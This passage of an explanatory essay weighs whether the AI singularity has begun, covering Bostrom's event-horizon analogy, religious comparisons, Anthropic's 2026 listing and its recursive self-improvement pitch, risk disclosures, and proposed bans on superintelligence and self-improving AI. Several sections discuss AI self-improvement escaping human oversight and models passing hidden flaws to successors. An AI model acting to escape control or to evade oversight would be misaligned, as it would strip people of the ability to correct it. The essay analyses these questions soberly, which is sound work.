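| The Week | People cannot keep up with how quickly AI improves itself | Accelerating change and intelligence explosion | Depends on what "keep up" means |
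| Live Science | People cannot predict the technology's advance | Event horizon | No, since some short-range forecasts still do fairly well |
| TechSpot | AI is smarter than people, and change is too fast to predict or control | Event horizon, plus control | No |
| Report | AI development outpaces human control | None of the three | Disputed |

One outlet could therefore report that the singularity had arguably begun and another that it had not, without either being wrong about what AI could do.

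### Crossing a horizon unnoticed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested why people might disagree even if they used the same definition. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and can never return, but at that moment "everything still seems the same as before".

Bostrom compares the process to a black hole because anyone who crosses the horizon cannot get back out and may not notice crossing. His claim is about whether the process can still be stopped. Vinge used the horizon to make a point about predicting the results, since nobody outside can see past it.

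If Bostrom is right, feelings are poor evidence for either side. Altman cannot establish that people have crossed the horizon by saying that this is the moment he has waited for all his life, and a sceptic cannot establish the opposite by pointing out that people still commute to work and that no machine rules the world. Marcus's remarks about rehiring and the missing age of abundance are partly this sort of sceptical argument.

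It may still be possible to know whether the singularity has begun. An astronaut who knows a black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is and check the ship's position, even if nothing looks different through the window. Doing the same for AI would require a reliable theory of when self-improvement becomes unstoppable and measurements of how close AI research is to that point. The models of research returns and generation times are early attempts at such a theory, but they cannot yet reliably locate the point. Anyone who announces that AI research has passed it, or confidently denies this, is claiming to know more than the models support.

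Saying that people have passed a point of no return also implies that they can no longer stop AI progress. If governments and companies stopped training more capable models next year and progress ended, Altman's claim that people were past the horizon in 2025 would turn out to be false. Only a successful stop could show this. If nobody tried to stop, continued progress would not show that stopping had been impossible.

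Besides making the comparison, Bostrom gives his own view. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. He compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". People can test whether current systems lack this ability, but the answer may not be decisive. A company can train each new model on what it learned from the last, so self-improvement could continue from one generation to the next even if no single system learned on the job.

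### How much of the disagreement is about facts?

Replacing the word "singularity" with a description can show whether people disagree about what is happening or only about the word. Altman, Clark, Bostrom and Axios could all accept that AI helps to build better AI. None of the statements from 2025 and 2026 claims that AI already does this without people. As Axios notes, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Altman and Russell probably agree on nearly all of this but disagree about whether to call it a singularity.

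Most of the disagreement about whether the singularity has begun is therefore about definitions. It has begun if "singularity" means that AI is noticeably speeding up some kinds of research, but not if it means that AI improves itself at a rising pace without human help, or that machines exceed people at practically everything. The verb "begun" adds to the confusion, since a process can begin long before it has any of the features it is named for.

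People still disagree about some present facts. Barrat thinks people have already lost control of AI, while Marcus thinks companies could switch it off and choose not to. The evidence about self-improvement can also be read in more than one way. Release dates that Shivam takes from Forbes show gaps of 444, 186 and then 73 days between Anthropic's leading models, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The second and third gaps were each about 60 percent shorter than the one before. Another reduction of that size would have made the next gap about 29 days, but the average for 2026 was roughly 60. The gaps have become much shorter, as an explosion would require, but they have stopped shrinking at the earlier rate. They are also an imperfect measure of generation time, because companies decide what to call a new model and when to release it.

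The largest factual disagreements are about what will happen next. Clark thinks full self-improvement may be possible in 2027. Klainerman expects people to keep making the major improvements to AI for the foreseeable future, and Marcus does not expect a singularity this decade. If AI has built a more capable successor without human help by the end of 2028, Clark's forecast will have been more accurate than Klainerman's, whatever either of them calls the result.

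## How the idea is used to persuade, sell and regulate

A claim about the singularity can change what people do even if nobody has shown it to be true. The idea has given some people hope of escaping death, helped companies raise money and given lawmakers a reason to write bills. Critics complain that it distracts from more urgent problems. These uses rely on different parts of the idea, and several would make sense even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

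### The comparison with religion

In 1991 Mark Potts, one of the Extropians, used "singularitarian" to mean someone who believes in the singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring it about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky insisted that the singularity was a secular, non-mystical event that would benefit the world.

Critics doubted that the singularity was a secular idea. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called it "the rapture for nerds", after the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008) and called the singularity an escapist fantasy that keeps engineers from helping with poverty, disease and climate change.

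The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil share a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, believers feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine that a human mind can move into. Geraci also argued that such promises bring robotics researchers prestige and funding.

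In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray describes how people have turned to science for the escape from death that religion used to offer. He writes about Victorian scholars who investigated séances and Bolsheviks who hoped technology would conquer death, and he sees Kurzweil as a modern example.

The parallels between the singularity and religious belief are real, but they don't show that the singularity won't happen. When the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had a beginning, the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation. In the 1960s, radio astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most of their colleagues accepted that Lemaître had been broadly right.

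The comparison is more useful for judging how much weight to give believers' confidence. If people believe in the singularity because they are afraid of dying, the number of believers is weak evidence for it. Armstrong and Sotala looked for one sign of this motive, predictions that AI would arrive just in time to save the forecaster, and found few.

Yudkowsky's history also fits poorly with the idea that belief in the singularity is simply a wish for comfort. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. Critics can answer that religions have a hell as well as a heaven, but if hope and fear are both signs of faith, nothing believers feel could be evidence against the comparison with religion.

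Kurzweil rejects the comparison and says that his predictions come from data on the growth of computing. Citing data is the right kind of answer, although the data support his forecasts of cheap computing much better than his hopes of immortality. The comparison hardly applies to the economists' version of the idea, which depends on the returns to research, because people can measure those returns whether or not they want an explosion.

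### Selling shares in a company that improves itself

Geraci wrote about research grants, but the sums involved are now much larger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the sale and accompanying private placements raised more than $107 billion, a record, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors paid $83 a share, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day.

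That valuation is about 43 times the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned over the 12 months to September, so investors were paying mainly for future growth. They could expect that growth without believing in an intelligence explosion, since revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

Anthropic included self-improvement in its pitch to investors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed the video it showed them, in which the co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", the company's term for discoveries that let it train the same model with fewer chips. A fourfold multiplier cuts the computing power needed to a quarter, and combining it with a twofold one cuts it to an eighth. Investors heard that this process could accelerate "as we approach recursive self-improvement".

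In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Other companies advertise the idea too. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed a model in March as "self-evolving".

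#### What is the "self"?

Two days before the listing, Salvaggio (2026) asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what "self" means in "recursive self-improvement". He argues that every automatic improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgement. In coding, the signal can be a test that the program passes or fails. Companies have used such signals to train models, which explains much of the models' recent progress in coding and mathematics. Salvaggio accepts that this progress is real, but he doesn't think it shows that models can do the parts of research that have no automatic test.

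Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would keep producing new ideas. Many AI agents are copies of one model, so they tend to try similar things. He compares the result to microphone feedback, in which the sound grows louder but turns into noise.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

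Later evidence is more favourable to AI. In the TasteVal test that Clark described in October, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted results better than a group of human experts. The agents tested in the summer may have been weaker models, or TasteVal's problems may be easier than producing a whole paper. Salvaggio's point about the signal doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because in both tests people chose the problems and decided how to grade the answers.

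The ambiguity of "self-improvement" is convenient for a company selling shares. The term can mean that a model builds its successor without people, as Anthropic defined it in June, or that a company improves its own staff, chips and models, as any company does when it reinvests its earnings. Anthropic could earn its investors large returns with people still involved at every step. Marcus called the June article a "bait and switch" because its evidence was about people coding faster with AI. That is a fair description of the evidence but not of the whole article, since Anthropic said openly that full self-improvement had not happened.

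### Are warnings good evidence of sincerity?

Companies that talk about self-improvement also publish warnings that seem to go against their interests. The risk section of Anthropic's public prospectus takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models that help build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly.

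In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) compared an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Risks filled roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's draft, and 38 of 277 for SpaceX.

However, a long list of risks is weak evidence of sincerity, because US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue those that don't. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied these disclosures in September with a prospectus in which a company could not guarantee that its products wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse. Such a warning also implies to investors that the product is extremely powerful.

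Anthropic's call in June for an option to pause AI development drew the same suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the call came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". A columnist in the Miami Herald wrote that Anthropic's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". But the timing alone proves little, because a company that releases products and issues warnings throughout the year will often do both in the same week.

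Mowshowitz writes that in its prospectus Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and tries to sound like a normal company. His reading counts against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to sell shares, since the most dramatic warnings would then probably appear in documents written for investors. It also weakens the reply that the prospectus is a brave confession.

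The cost of a warning to the company is a better guide. Anthropic gave up some sales in the spring by withholding its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Playtech, in *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, reports another step that may prove costly. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it might be approaching its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. By 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company was treating the threshold as reached, which obliges it to consider stronger safeguards. It also began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, so the same acceleration served in separate documents as a warning and a reason to buy.

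Other warnings have hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic cited AI's growing ability to speed up its own development as a reason to make the model less useful to people building rival frontier models. It did not plan to tell users when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but abandoned it after researchers protested.

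The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued that if a company with the best model really wants progress to slow, it should ban itself from using that model for frontier research. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because he would let everyone else use the model, and one of them could build a better one. His challenge to Anthropic's sincerity is stronger. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

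Some warnings come from people with less to gain. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of risking human extinction by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Klainerman writes that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days. Giving up a job at a company about to go public is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, although he could still be wrong about AI.

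### Attention, money and politicised doubt

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who accepted that superhuman AI was possible in principle, argued in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015) that alarm about it distracts people from a nearer danger. He feared that people would hand important decisions to machines that didn't understand what they were doing, and would lose the skills to manage without them. This could happen with no further breakthroughs in AI.

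Thorstad complained to Into AI Safety that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and possibly billions, towards AI safety. Some of that money could have gone to health programmes that save a life for about $5,000. He also objects that people worried about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", which makes it harder to fund work on other dangers, such as military uses of AI.

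The programme's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that donors spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024, of which $136 million came from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave about $280 million to global health and wellbeing that year. At $5,000 a life, the money it spent on AI safety could have saved around 27,000 people, which is a serious loss if the grants achieved nothing.

However, Haimes's total is below the range Thorstad gave, and the singularity hypothesis explains only part of that money. Thorstad said that many people in the field had moved on to arguments for AI risk that don't involve an intelligence explosion. It is also unclear whether the money would otherwise have gone to health.

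The idea may have had a larger effect on investors than on donors. Private investment in AI came to about $150 billion in 2024, more than 800 times what donors spent on AI safety. Nobody has measured how much of that investment was due to hopes of a singularity, but even 1 percent would be about eight times the donations.

The evidence about public concern is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments do not show how such stories affect donors or legislators, who have fixed budgets and limited time.

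People can also promote doubt about the singularity to serve their own interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2018) compared superintelligence with tobacco, industrial chemicals and climate change. In those cases, companies that wanted to avoid regulation only had to persuade people that scientists were still uncertain, not prove that their products were safe. They often did this by promoting experts who already had doubts. Baum thought the same tactic would work especially well for superintelligence, because the uncertainty is real and sceptics are easy to find.

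In 2018, Baum judged that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, and his argument doesn't show that any particular sceptic is insincere. But he expected companies to play down the danger to protect their profits. By 2026, AI companies could also profit from the belief that their products were about to become superhuman. A company might therefore emphasise the power of its models to investors and the uncertainty of the risks to regulators. Comparing what a company tells each audience is a better test than asking whether it believes in the singularity.

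### Reasons for new laws

Several proposals in 2026 invoked self-improvement or superintelligence. Anthropic called for an option to pause, and in July a group of researchers published a statement on preparing to slow AI. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier". Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later.

In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be near a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

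| Proposal | What it would limit | What has to be true about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause option and Amodei's pacing | Development of the most advanced models | Progress is outrunning safety research and institutions |
| July statement | Nothing yet, as it concerns preparation | A slowdown might become necessary |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Superintelligence is possible and too dangerous to build |
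| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI that builds better AI | The loop could escape human oversight |
| Burnham's international compact | AI without human oversight, disclosure of risks or independent checks | Advanced AI can do serious harm |

None of these proposals depends on the full singularity hypothesis. A ban on superintelligence would make as much sense if engineers built it slowly. Burnham's warning comes closest to the hypothesis, because a tipping point implies a process that keeps itself going, but the measures he proposed would be useful even without a tipping point.

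Governments don't need to be certain of a danger before they act. For example, they require earthquake-resistant buildings in places where a severe earthquake is unlikely in any given year. The greater a measure's drawbacks, the more likely the danger has to be to justify it. A small chance of runaway AI might justify making companies report how they use AI in research, but stopping AI development worldwide requires a much stronger case because it would delay new medicines and other benefits.

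#### Defining what to ban

A law against superintelligence is hard to write because nobody can be sure that a system exceeds people at practically everything until someone has built and tested it. This is a reason to ban precursors as well, but a list that is too broad will include ordinary products. Reason magazine made this objection to the Sanders and Casar bill in November, under a headline saying that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

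A ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar difficulty. If it covered any AI that helps build AI, it would outlaw what leading companies already do. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Tom's Hardware reports that AI generated 75 percent of new code at Google by April, which engineers then approved. If the ban covered only AI that works without people, a company could comply by paying one employee to approve every change. Lawmakers could instead limit the pace of progress, but estimates such as METR's are too uncertain for a court to rely on. It might be easier to specify which decisions people must make and how much time they must be given to review them.

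A slowdown would also be difficult to enforce. Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said that each company would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. But an improvement to software, unlike a missile, may leave nothing for inspectors to see. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. He may be right about voluntary agreements, but a law would not need Musk's consent.

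Klainerman worries that warnings like Coxon's could start a moralising movement that demands a complete halt to AI research. His doubts about self-sustaining improvement are a good argument against halting research because of the singularity alone. But some people want to slow AI because companies already struggle to test each new model before the next one arrives, and his doubts don't affect that argument.

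### Questions to ask about a public statement

Readers can ask the same few questions about any statement on the singularity, whether it comes from an executive, a critic or a politician. One example is Anthropic's claim, in a video for investors, that "Claude will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself" and that the number of these multipliers will therefore "grow faster and faster".

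1. *Which meaning of the singularity is involved?* The sentence describes self-improvement at a rising pace, which is the beginning of an intelligence explosion. It makes no claim about superintelligence or an unknowable future.
2. *Is it about the present or the future?* It is a forecast. The video also includes a present achievement, in which Mythos got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days with almost no human help. Earlier work of this kind had taken dozens of engineers months. But adapting software to a new chip is a different task from discovering better ways to train models.
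3. *What would people still do?* "Entirely by itself" applies to the discoveries. People might still choose the goals, decide which discoveries to use and pay for the chips.
4. *What is growing, and on what scale?* The sentence is about the number of multipliers, not their size. Ten multipliers of 1.1 give a combined saving of 2.6, which is less than a single fourfold one. If the discoveries became smaller as they became more frequent, the sentence could be true while progress slowed.
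5. *What would show that it was wrong, and by when?* The sentence has no date, so it can't fail yet. Anthropic could make it testable by naming a year and saying how many multipliers of a given size Claude should have found alone by then.
6. *Who can check?* METR can in part, but readers can't, because Anthropic redacted the relevant estimates.
7. *What does the speaker gain if people believe it?* Anthropic was selling shares. That is a reason to ask for more evidence, not a reason to conclude that the forecast is false.
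8. *Would a weaker claim support the same decision?* An investor could do well if Claude only helped people to find multipliers sooner. A lawmaker deciding whether people are about to lose control of AI research would need to know whether Claude could really do it alone.
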